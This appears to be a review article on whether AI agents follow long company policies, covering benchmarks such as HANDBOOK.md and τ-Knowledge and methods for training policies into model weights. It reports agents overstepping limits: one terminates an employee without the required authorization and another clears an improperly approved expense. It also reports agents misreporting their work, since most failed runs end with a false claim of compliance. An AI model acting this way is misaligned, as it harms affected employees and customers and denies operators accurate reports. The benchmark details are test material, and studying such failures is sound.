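A tester can remove these difficulties one at a time. The tester can give the agent only the two relevant passages so it doesn't have to search for them, repeat them just before the decision so it doesn't have to remember them, and merge them into one sentence so it doesn't have to combine them. If the agent still cancels the booking, it is failing to act on a rule it has just been shown. Nobody seems to have run this whole sequence, but several experiments cover parts of it.

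### Handbooks of up to 124 pages

*HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) has 65 office tasks built around long company handbooks. The agent works as an employee with access to files, email, chat and a calendar, and there is no simulated customer. Experts wrote ten base handbooks for fictional companies in finance, medical billing, insurance, logistics and human resources (HR). The median handbook is 37 pages, or about 15,000 tokens, and the longest is 124 pages. They are PDF, Word or HTML files, so the agent has to use its tools to read them.

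The rules depend on one another. A procedure in one section may need approval from a person named in another, use a template from a third, and have a deadline set in a fourth.

Each task has its own edited version of a base handbook. For example, a lab result might be valid for six months in one version and twelve in another. An agent that has memorized the base handbook will make mistakes wherever the task's version differs from it. This applies the idea of policy randomization to a test. Each task comes with only one version, so the benchmark doesn't give a pair score. It also can't show how much of the difficulty comes from length, because no task has a short handbook for comparison.

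A program checks each run against an average of 12.7 criteria per task, and the run passes only if it meets all of them. About 72% of the criteria require a certain result, and the rest forbid one. In one task, the agent has to schedule exit interviews at a university. The calendar starts with 283 events and must end with exactly 286, so an agent that adds the three right interviews and one wrong one fails.

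The next table shows the best score at the benchmark's release in June 2026, some results from July, and the top six from November. The November figures come from the leaderboards shared by HANDBOOK.md and Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, another set of office tasks.

| Leaderboard | Model | Runs passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.9 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 36.2 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 23.5 |
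| July 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 52.3 |
| November 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 47.7 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 47.1 |
| November 2026 | Grok 4.7 | 44.0 |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 36.6 |
| November 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | 33.9 |

The best score more than doubled in about five months. The strict scoring makes agents look worse at individual rules than they are. If the criteria were independent, an agent that met each one 95% of the time would pass about 52% of runs. Allowing one missed criterion raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 21.9% to about 46%. But Panavas and colleagues point out that the missed criterion is often an important control, such as an approval, so an operator may not want to allow the miss.

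More reasoning had small and inconsistent effects. It raised Claude Opus 4.8's score by 3.0 points, made no difference for GPT-5.5, and lowered GLM 5.2's score by 2.7 points. With 260 runs per model, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

### Failures with the rule in hand

Panavas and colleagues read through failed runs and found four recurring patterns.

An agent can follow a recent request even when it conflicts with a standing rule. In one HR task, the handbook allows the agent to start an involuntary termination only with written authorization from one of two named people. A vice president who is not one of them emails an order to terminate an employee immediately. In every run the researchers examined, GPT-5.5 carried out the order, revoking the employee's access and announcing the departure. In one run, it searched for the written authorization, found none, and went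 ahead anyway.

An agent can also run a check and then fail to act on the result. In one finance task, a manager had to approve any item over $5,000. Claude Opus 4.8 found an approval for a $7,500 expense and looked up who had posted it, which turned out to be the same junior analyst who had spent the money. In its reasoning, the model then confused the analyst with the finance controller and cleared the item.

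Sometimes the agent skips a check that the policy requires. A specialty pharmacy's handbook forbids sending an insurer lab results more than six months old. Gemini 3.5 Flash sent a result that was one day too old without opening the file, although the date was in the file's name.

Nearly every failed run ended with a report that the agent had followed the handbook. An operator who reviews only these reports would miss most of the failures.

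Panavas and colleagues conclude that a handbook works like one more search result, whose influence fades as the task goes on. These examples don't clearly show that its influence fades. GPT-5.5 was still following the authorization rule when it searched for the authorization, and Opus 4.8 still took into account that it needed a manager's approval but mixed up the people involved. Both found the right rule but failed to apply it correctly, much like the Skyway agents that paid ineligible customers.

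The wording of the HR task may have contributed. Surge AI reports that the user told the agent to complete any actions due "within X days" now instead of deferring them. An agent could take this as a reason not to put the termination on hold. Rerunning the task without that instruction would be an easy way to test this.

An agent also can't succeed by always ranking the handbook above email. In the exit-interview task, the author of the procedure changes it by email, and the user tells the agent to follow the email if the two conflict. The agent has to use both the handbook and the request to work out who has the authority to change or override a rule.

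### Forgetting a rule during a long session

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) varied instruction length directly, though for coding agents. The instruction file told Claude Code to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The file had 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines, and only the text around this rule changed. McMillan also varied the rule's position, split the instructions over several files, and added a second file that contradicted the rule.

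The rule is useful for a test because no model would follow it without being told to. Without an instruction file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions, so whenever it did appear, the agent had taken it from the file.

Over 1,650 sessions, none of these four changes had a detectable effect. The evidence of no effect is stronger for length and contradiction than for position and splitting. But the experiment had only a 70% chance of detecting a 10-point effect of length, and 500 lines is probably shorter than most of the handbooks in HANDBOOK.md.

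The agent became less reliable as it worked. Each additional function was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of including the comment. At a constant rate, an agent that initially included the comment 90% of the time would include it about 79% of the time after 15 more functions. The actual decline was uneven, and it appeared in only two of the three longer tasks. Many of the first omissions came within the first three or four functions. McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test for it, so it needs confirmation.

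If the same is true of customer service, an agent may be more likely to break a simple rule because of a long conversation than because of a long document. But this rule applied everywhere and had no exceptions, so the agent never had to find it again or combine it with another rule. A longer document could still make finding and combining rules harder.

### Searching 698 banking documents

The banking domain of τ-Knowledge makes finding the rules much harder. Its 698 documents contain about 195,000 tokens and cover internal procedures and products such as savings accounts and credit cards. On average, a task requires 9.5 tool calls and information from 18.6 documents.

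The documents began as a database of products and their features, such as fees and interest rates. Language models spread these details over articles that resemble a bank's help pages. People then wrote the tasks with a model's help, adding and linking documents as needed.

The documents also name 51 tools that the agent can't use until it finds them there. An agent without the documents passes only about 2% of tasks. Even such a low pass rate isn't strong evidence that agents read the rules, because deleting the documents also takes away the tools.

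Shi and colleagues compared several ways of giving an agent the documents:

- Keyword search ranks documents by the words they share with the agent's query.
- Embedding search turns the query and each document into lists of numbers and ranks documents by how close these are, so it can match different words with similar meanings.
- A terminal lets the agent explore the documents as files with ordinary commands, for example to list them, search for a phrase or open one.
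- The whole collection can go directly into the prompt.
- In a best-case test, the prompt contains only the documents that the task requires.

Each search with the first two methods returns ten documents, and the agent can search any number of times. The table gives the percentage of tasks passed on a single attempt in the original experiments, using the better of two embedding models.

| Access to the documents | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Opus | Gemini 3 Pro |
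|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection in the prompt | about 12 | – | about 12 |
| Keyword search | 24.5 | 17.8 | 13.7 |
| Embedding search | 24.7 | 19.6 | 12.9 |
| Terminal | 25.5 | 24.7 | 15.7 |
| Only the required documents | 32.7 | 39.7 | 33.3 |

The first and last rows are close to a controlled test of length. The tasks and relevant rules are the same, but one prompt has about 195,000 tokens of documents and the other averages roughly 5,000. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each scored about 21 points lower with the longer prompt, so length clearly matters at this scale, even when the agent doesn't have to search.

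Even the best model failed 60% of tasks when it was given only the documents it needed. Together, those documents are about a third as long as the median handbook in HANDBOOK.md. Perfect search would have reduced Claude 4.5 Opus's shortfall from 75 points to 60.

### Combining rules and checking claims

Some of the remaining failures come from rules that interact. In one task, a customer wants the savings account with the highest interest rate. Some documents advertise a bonus rate for customers who also take a certain credit card, but another account pays more without the card. Many agents recommended the account with the bonus. In another task, the customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, so the increase has to come first, but many agents handled the requests in the order the customer made them.

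Shi and colleagues used language models to explain and group the failed runs. They attributed about 14.5% of failures to interacting products and 5% to the order of steps. Poor searches and unjustified assumptions made up about 23%. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents considered only credit cards. Another 4% came from agents believing customers without checking, for example by paying out when a customer claimed that the bank had approved a dispute. These four groups cover less than half of the failures.

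Newer models do better. In a later update, Shi and colleagues let each model choose between keyword search, embeddings and a terminal. GPT-5.5 passed 37.4% of tasks on a single attempt, compared with 25.5% for GPT-5.2 at launch, and its pass^4 was 20.6%, compared with 9.3%. It also made about half as many searches, with more precise queries. The strongest agents searched again when the customer mentioned something new, such as a medical emergency. Weaker ones searched once at the start and kept to their original plan.

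Scores have since passed 50%. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* page lists Qwen3.8 Max at 51.3%, Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. These scores differ by less than one task out of 97, and Dong and colleagues cite 55.2% for the same Qwen model, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is best. Frontier models were already scoring above 80% in the airline, retail and telecom domains when GPT-5.5 led in banking.

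All the banking tasks share one collection of documents, so a high score after training on them wouldn't show that an agent can search an unfamiliar collection. HANDBOOK.md reduces this problem by using separate versions.

### Moving, hiding or deleting the same rules

Devanathan and colleagues tested the documents themselves more directly. In one part of Context2Agent Bench, they took 17 rules and 67 customer tickets from Redwood, the company that sells access to language models, and wrote five versions of its documents:

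- The complete version states every rule clearly.
- The fragmented version splits the same sentences over several related pages.
- The incomplete version deletes decisive clauses from two of the rules.
- The conflicting version adds dated drafts and archived pages that contradict current rules.
- The noisy version mixes the policy pages with unrelated company documents.

Seven builder models each wrote a support agent from every version. As before, all the agents ran on the same model, and here they also faced the same cooperative customers, so most of the difference between versions should come from the documents.

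Deleting the clauses lowered the pass rate the most, by a median of 15 points compared with the complete version. Splitting the rules lowered it much less, and the contradictions and unrelated pages left accuracy about the same.

In the incomplete version, an agent should leave a field alone or hand the ticket to a human if the documents don't determine the answer. One deleted clause named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. With six of the seven builders, agents failed every ticket that depended on that clause. They sent the requests to a team named only in a note marked as no longer applicable, and assured customers that this was the right team.

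This failure differs from ignoring a rule, because the agents seem to have searched for an answer and accepted the closest thing they found. Ordinary τ-bench tasks would rarely catch it, since each is meant to have a single outcome determined by the policy.

Noise and contradictions had a mild effect because most builders removed the irrelevant or outdated pages before the agent handled any customer requests. Each version had only 22 to 60 documents, so these builders could read them all. The drafts also had clear dates or labels, which real ones may lack. Each builder made only one agent per version, so small differences could be due to chance.

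Search matters more in Skyway's much larger collection. Replacing a search index with a terminal raised pass rates by 9 to 10 points for both the original documents and rewritten notes. An index returns separate passages, which can cut a rule off from its conditions or from a heading that marks the page as a draft. With a terminal, the agent can read the whole page.

Agents given the original documents and a terminal almost never failed because a rule was missing, but even when they had the rule available, they made mistakes on about four in ten tickets. Agents given rewritten prompts and workflows did so on about one in four. Agents seem more likely to misread an exception or forget to ask the customer something when they have to piece a rule together from many noisy pages.

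### Why finding the expected passage is a poor measure

Developers often evaluate a search system separately from the agent. They mark the passage that governs each case and measure recall@k, the share of cases in which that passage is among the first k results. The airline classifier experiment by Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein shows how misleading a separate evaluation can be.

Four search methods, tested on 122 statements from the airline tasks and 51 from the retail tasks, ranked the governing rule among the first five results in only 18% to 24% of airline cases and 55% to 60% of retail cases. The rule's median position in the airline cases was about 45th.

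They then used a simpler classifier to estimate how accurate the search would have to be. A short structured summary of the case reliably beat the raw conversation only when the exact rule was present in at least 75% of cases. This suggests that all four search systems would be nearly useless. Yet the main classifier scored almost as well with the top search result as with the governing rule, even though that result was the governing rule in only 7% of cases.

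By an embedding measure of similarity, the retrieved statements were much closer to the customer's situation than random statements were (0.55 against 0.26). They were no closer to the right rule (0.39 against 0.40), so they weren't the same rule in different words. This fits the earlier explanation that the classifier benefited from text resembling the case.

The result also depended on training. For some classifiers with too little training, and for the one with the most aggressive training, F1 fell by about 0.15 when the search result replaced the governing rule. And a loosely related passage might be enough to choose among the classifier's three verdicts, but an agent that has to pay exactly $175 needs the passage that states that amount.

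τ-Knowledge provides some evidence from full agents. A terminal gave better scores than the other search methods on average without consistently bringing up more of the required documents. The agent also matters as much as the search system. With the same embedding model, Claude 4.5 Opus saw 57% of the required documents during a task, while GPT-5.2 without reasoning saw 28%, because the two models wrote different queries.

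Developers should therefore measure what the agent does with the passages it retrieves. They could run the same cases with the passages the system retrieved, with the passages that govern each case, and with unrelated passages of the same length. To test policy reading, they should also build counterfactual pairs by editing rules in the document collection. An agent that doesn't retrieve the edited rule, or ignores it, will fail the pair.

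### What an agent learns from short policies

τ-bench's airline and retail tasks always put the whole policy in the prompt, so training on them gives an agent no practice at searching for rules. The agent does get some practice at remembering rules over a conversation and at combining a few conditions, such as membership level and cabin class. It also practices acting on rules, since some tasks require it to refuse a request.

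Searching should therefore transfer worst, which fits the very low banking scores of agents trained on airline and retail. Memorization could make transfer even worse, because an agent has to detect that a rule is missing before it will search for it, and an agent that has memorized a refund window may not search for one. Training in which the policy always covers the case also never rewards an agent for detecting a missing rule.

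On the other hand, many of the failures with long documents happened after the agent had found the rule. If training on a short policy taught an agent to stop when a required approval was missing, that skill should help with a 100-page handbook too. Short policies can still be useful for training, but the agent would need other practice at finding the rules.

No one seems to have published an experiment that varies the length of policies during training. *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) comes closest. It trains a 35-billion-parameter agent with RL, first on instructions that a program can check, such as length limits or required keywords, and then on tasks that require learning from long texts. The paper reports that the model comes to rely less on memorized expectations, which is encouraging, but the training data doesn't consist of operators' policies. HANDBOOK.md's tasks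 can also serve as RL environments, though a developer who trains on them can't also use them as a test.

An experiment on length could present one set of formal rules for an airline in three ways: as a 3-page policy, as part of a 40-page handbook, and as 100 separate documents that the agent has to search. The developer would train one agent on each version and a fourth on a mixture, using the same number of conversations for each. Every part of the handbook should decide some of the training tasks, because the agent would learn to skip pages that never affected a case.

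All four agents would then serve a new airline under pairs of policies that differ in one rule, with pairs at each of the three lengths. If the agent trained on 3 pages gets most pairs right at that length but fails at 40 pages, the developer can repeat the failed cases with just the relevant passages in the prompt. If the agent succeeds, it can read a rule but can't find it in a long document, and practice with longer policies or a better search system may be enough to fix the problem.

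## When is it better to train the policy into the model?

Some operators may want a model to memorize their rules, even though memorization has so far looked like a fault. A call-center worker doesn't reread the handbook before every call. If a policy is long, rarely changes and applies to millions of conversations, training it into the model may be cheaper than sending it with each one.

### What it costs to send the policy

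The agent receives the whole policy again each time it replies or uses a tool. *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, by researchers at the University of Illinois and Amazon, estimates that τ-bench's short policies make up about 35% of its input. Some policies in commercial use have reached about 50,000 tokens. A policy of that length would add about a million tokens of input over a conversation with 20 model calls.

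Training the policy into the model saves money if

N × n × P × c > T

where N is the number of conversations before the policy next changes, n is the number of model calls in each, P is the policy's length in tokens, c is the cost per token, and T is the cost of training and testing. Suppose input costs 10 cents per million tokens and T is $20,000. A 50,000-token policy then costs 10 cents per conversation, so training pays off after 200,000 conversations. A 1,000-token policy would need 10 million. Many providers also charge less for text they have recently processed, which lowers c and pushes the break-even point further away.

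### Replacing the text with an identifier

The Illinois and Amazon researchers replace the policy with a short identifier, such as "Policy-1356X". They want the model to act on the identifier as it would on the full text. In deployment, other software would choose the identifier for each request.

The simplest way to train the policy into the model is SFT on correct conversations that contain the identifier instead of the policy. But each conversation covers only the rules that come up in it, so the model needs many conversations. The researchers therefore add a stage of continued pretraining before SFT, in which the model learns to predict every token of the training text, not just the agent's.

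To produce the text for this stage, a language model first sorts the policy's rules into four types.

| Type of rule | Example from the airline policy | Main training material |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Refunds arrive in 5 to 7 business days | Paraphrases, questions and answers |
| Behavioral | Get an explicit yes before any change | Example conversations that follow the rule |
| Simple conditional | Cancel a trip only if the customer hasn't flown any part of it | Questions and worked cases |
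| Complex conditional | Free bags depend on membership and cabin | Questions on every branch and worked cases |

A worked case for the baggage rule takes a customer and a reservation from the database and calculates how many bags the customer has to pay for. The researchers generate about 5,000 such cases for each conditional rule, or about 125,000 for a policy with 25 of these rules. They then run SFT on ordinary conversations.

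### Policies with adjustable difficulty

To test the method, the researchers built CC-Gen, a program that generates policies along with databases, tools and requests. It controls four kinds of complexity:

- Environmental complexity is the number of databases the agent works with.
- Task complexity is the number of task types in the policy and the number of values the agent must calculate for each.
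- Workflow complexity is the depth of the if-else conditions in a rule.
- Query complexity comes from special requirements in the user's request. The experiments sampled requests at random instead of controlling this.

The rules are abstract. For example, one requires the larger of a database value and 48. A model can't guess such rules, but they don't look much like customer service rules, and each user states the whole request in one message.

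With the policy in the prompt, Qwen3-8B's success rate fell only from 91% with 3 databases to 88% with 10. Deeper conditions lowered success rates far more. On policies with 12 task types, Qwen3-32B fell from 71% with one level of conditions to 11% with three.

### How well the memorized policies worked

The training shortened prompts by up to 97.3% on CC-Gen's policies. This table gives the percentage of tasks solved on policies with five task types. The second column is for the untrained model, and the others are for models that received only the identifier.

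| Model and depth of conditions | Policy in prompt | SFT, 1,000 examples | Full method, 1,000 examples | SFT, 30,000 examples | Full method, 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, one level | 7 | 4 | 57 | 98 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, three levels | 1 | 0 | 36 | 52 | 85 |
| Qwen3-32B, one level | 82 | 3 | 44 | 78 | 80 |
| Qwen3-32B, three levels | 53 | 1 | 16 | 36 | 47 |

Continued pretraining helped most when examples were scarce or conditions were deep. Qwen2.5 rose from 1% to 85%, but the trained model was trained on 30,000 correct solutions to the same kinds of task, and the untrained one had none. The gain therefore doesn't show that memorizing a policy works better than reading it. A fairer comparison would train a second model on the same solutions with the policy in its prompt.

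Qwen3-32B, which could already apply these policies fairly well, scored slightly lower after training. It did better when the SFT examples contained its own reasoning instead of reasoning the researchers had prepared, reaching 58% on the harder policy. Training on four policies together worked about as well as training on each separately, though all four had only one level of conditions.

The researchers also tried the method on τ-bench's retail tasks, again with the whole request in the first message. Qwen3-32B attempted 500 training tasks, and its 282 successful attempts became the SFT data.

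| Version of Qwen3-32B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Untrained, policy in the prompt | 26.96% |
| SFT only, no policy in the prompt | 23.48% |
| Full method, no policy in the prompt | 28.70% |

The full method shortened the input by 34.8%, which is nearly all of the policy's share. The scores correspond to 31, 27 and 33 of the 115 retail tasks. A gain of two tasks in a single run could easily be chance, but the model at least didn't get noticeably worse without the document. It's harder to say how much it memorized, because retail rules are easy to guess and the comparison has no score for the untrained model without the policy. The airline policy would have been a better test.

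Memorizing how to complete tasks also differs from knowing the rules. Qwen3-32B answered questions about its policy, and a language model graded the answers out of 100. Before training, Qwen3-32B scored 76 with the policy in its prompt. After training with the full method and 1,000 SFT examples, it scored 59 without the policy. With 30,000 examples, the score fell to 13, even though the model's success rate on tasks had risen from 16% to 47%. A customer service agent like this might process a refund correctly but tell the customer the wrong deadline.

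### Moving other text into the weights

*Cortex*, by researchers at Zhejiang University and ByteDance, uses the model as its own teacher. The model usually writes questions for which a given text would be useful, then answers them with the text in its prompt. A copy without the text learns to match the original's word probabilities and internal activations. One version of the method, Synaptic, makes small changes to existing weights, and the other, Structural, adds new ones. The main measure is the share of the text's benefit that survives when the text is gone:

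(score after training − score without the text) / (score with the text − score without the text)

On τ²-bench, GPT-OSS-20B solved 60.3% of tasks without the text and 64.7% with it. After training, it solved 62.0% with Structural and 56.3% with Synaptic, so Structural kept 38.5% of the benefit and Synaptic did worse than no text (−92.3%). These shares are very uncertain because the text added only 13 successes in 300 attempts. The text was also a summary of lessons from training tasks, such as successful strategies and common mistakes, rather than a policy.

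Cortex's experiments with facts may be more informative about policies. After Qwen2.5-14B learned 50 new facts one at a time with Structural, it correctly answered 95.3% of direct questions about them, but only 49.4% of questions that required a further inference. An agent mostly needs to make such inferences from its rules, such as working out what a refund window means for a particular order.

Adding facts one at a time could also erase earlier ones. When training kept repeating questions about earlier facts, the model still answered over 96% of them correctly after learning 25 more facts. Without this repetition, accuracy fell to 40.5% with Structural and 8.0% with Synaptic. An operator who adds rules to a model one by one would probably have to keep training it on the old ones.

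### A company that keeps its rules in the prompt

*CARE* (October 2026) describes a different approach at Keeta, Meituan's food-delivery service, which trained a 31-billion-parameter model to replace GPT-5.4 in customer service across seven regions. The model receives its standard operating procedure (SOP), tool definitions and other instructions as input, and Keeta's staff can change them at any time.

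The first version imitated past conversations. It then began serving some of the customers, and its mistakes became the training data for five updates. Each update works as follows:

1. An outside language model inspects conversations around the clock, and an independent review confirms the failures.
2. A further check determines whether the model, the SOP, a tool or something else was at fault. Only the model's own errors go into training.
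3. The system cuts each failed conversation at the first wrong decision and writes the smallest correction that complies with the SOP in force at the time.
4. The model makes the decision again from the original input. A frozen copy of the model receives the same input plus an explanation of the mistake and the correction, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the copy's.

For each token, the loss in the last step is

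max(0, Σ q(v) × [log q(v) − log p(v)])

where p(v) is the model's probability for token v, q(v) is the copy's, and the sum covers the copy's 32 most likely tokens. The model never sees the explanation or the correction, so it has to learn to make the right decision from the ordinary input, which includes the SOP.

Keeta keeps corrections made under old SOPs, and the input for each includes the SOP it was made under. The same request can therefore have different right answers in the training set, as in policy randomization. But nobody revises the SOPs to create such conflicts, and the last update used only 280 corrections, so the training set may contain few conflicts.

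When Keeta revises an SOP, the deployed model receives the new text immediately, with no change to its weights. Inspectors judge its later conversations by the new rules, and any failures go into the next update. Software also generates a new set of test conversations from the revised SOP. A new version of the model must score at least as well as the deployed one on these tests, then pass a comparison with GPT-5.4 on real customers and get human approval.

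Over the five updates, the rate of confirmed failures in 559 simulated cases fell from 6.42% to 1.97%, while GPT-5.4's rate was 4.60%. The share of cases that passed the separate outcome test rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, still below GPT-5.4's 96.8%. Customer satisfaction started 4.6 points below GPT-5.4's and ended statistically indistinguishable from it.

Serving every customer with the new model would cut the cost per order by 70.5%, not counting research and extra staff. Keeta still sends the SOP to this model, so an operator worried about cost can consider a smaller model instead of a shorter prompt.

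CARE also suggests that small updates can go badly wrong. When the researchers used ordinary SFT on the few corrections for the last update, the model began calling tools continuously, and they had to stop the experiment. An operator who wants to change one memorized rule may have just as few examples to train on.

### Does the old rule survive a revision?

The Illinois and Amazon researchers tested what happens when the rules change after training. In one test, Qwen3-32B received the identifier and the text of the changed rules. In the other, it received a complete new policy in the prompt. The table gives success rates for the policy with three levels of conditions.

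| Training | Original policy | Some rules changed | Completely new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with the policy in the prompt | 53 | 53 | 53 |
| SFT, 30,000 examples | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Full method, 1,000 examples | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Full method, 30,000 examples | 47 | 25 | 5 |

The most worrying result is in the last column. Both models were given the whole new policy, yet the trained model solved only 5% of tasks. Memorizing one policy had left it almost unable to apply another. Its score on IFEval, a standard test of following simple instructions, barely changed, so an operator who relied on that test would have missed the problem.

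The old rules may have caused the errors, but so may the unfamiliar prompts, since all the task training used an identifier instead of a full policy. To check whether the model was applying the old rules, the researchers could calculate each answer under both the old and new rules and count how many wrong answers match the old ones.

It is also unclear whether retraining on a revised policy removes the old version, because none of the three projects tested this. Cortex's 50 facts are compatible with one another, so no fact had to replace an earlier one. CARE doesn't measure how well a deployed model follows later revisions, or whether a new version of the model still follows an older SOP when given one. It describes the benefit of mixing SOP versions as "argued rather than measured" and lists tests of models on several versions as planned work.

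A new identifier for the revised policy means nothing to the model until the model has trained on it. In the meantime, the operator has to send the new text, which is what the trained model handled worst. The operator should therefore keep the original model available and switch back to it whenever the policy changes.

### Choosing between the prompt and the weights

Training the policy into the model makes the most sense for a company that runs its own model, has one very long policy and a lot of traffic, and knows about policy changes well in advance. The company also needs a reliable way to generate worked cases and, ideally, tools that block the most serious mistakes.

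The prompt is the better place for rules that can change overnight, for example because of a new law or a fraud problem. It also suits short policies, models that serve many operators, and agents that often have to explain the rules. If the cost is still too high, the operator can try a smaller model first, as Keeta did.

An operator could also train the stable procedure into the model and keep fees, limits and deadlines in the prompt. The 25% success rate with changed rules shows that this won't work automatically. Training would have to randomize those values so that the model learns to take them from the prompt.
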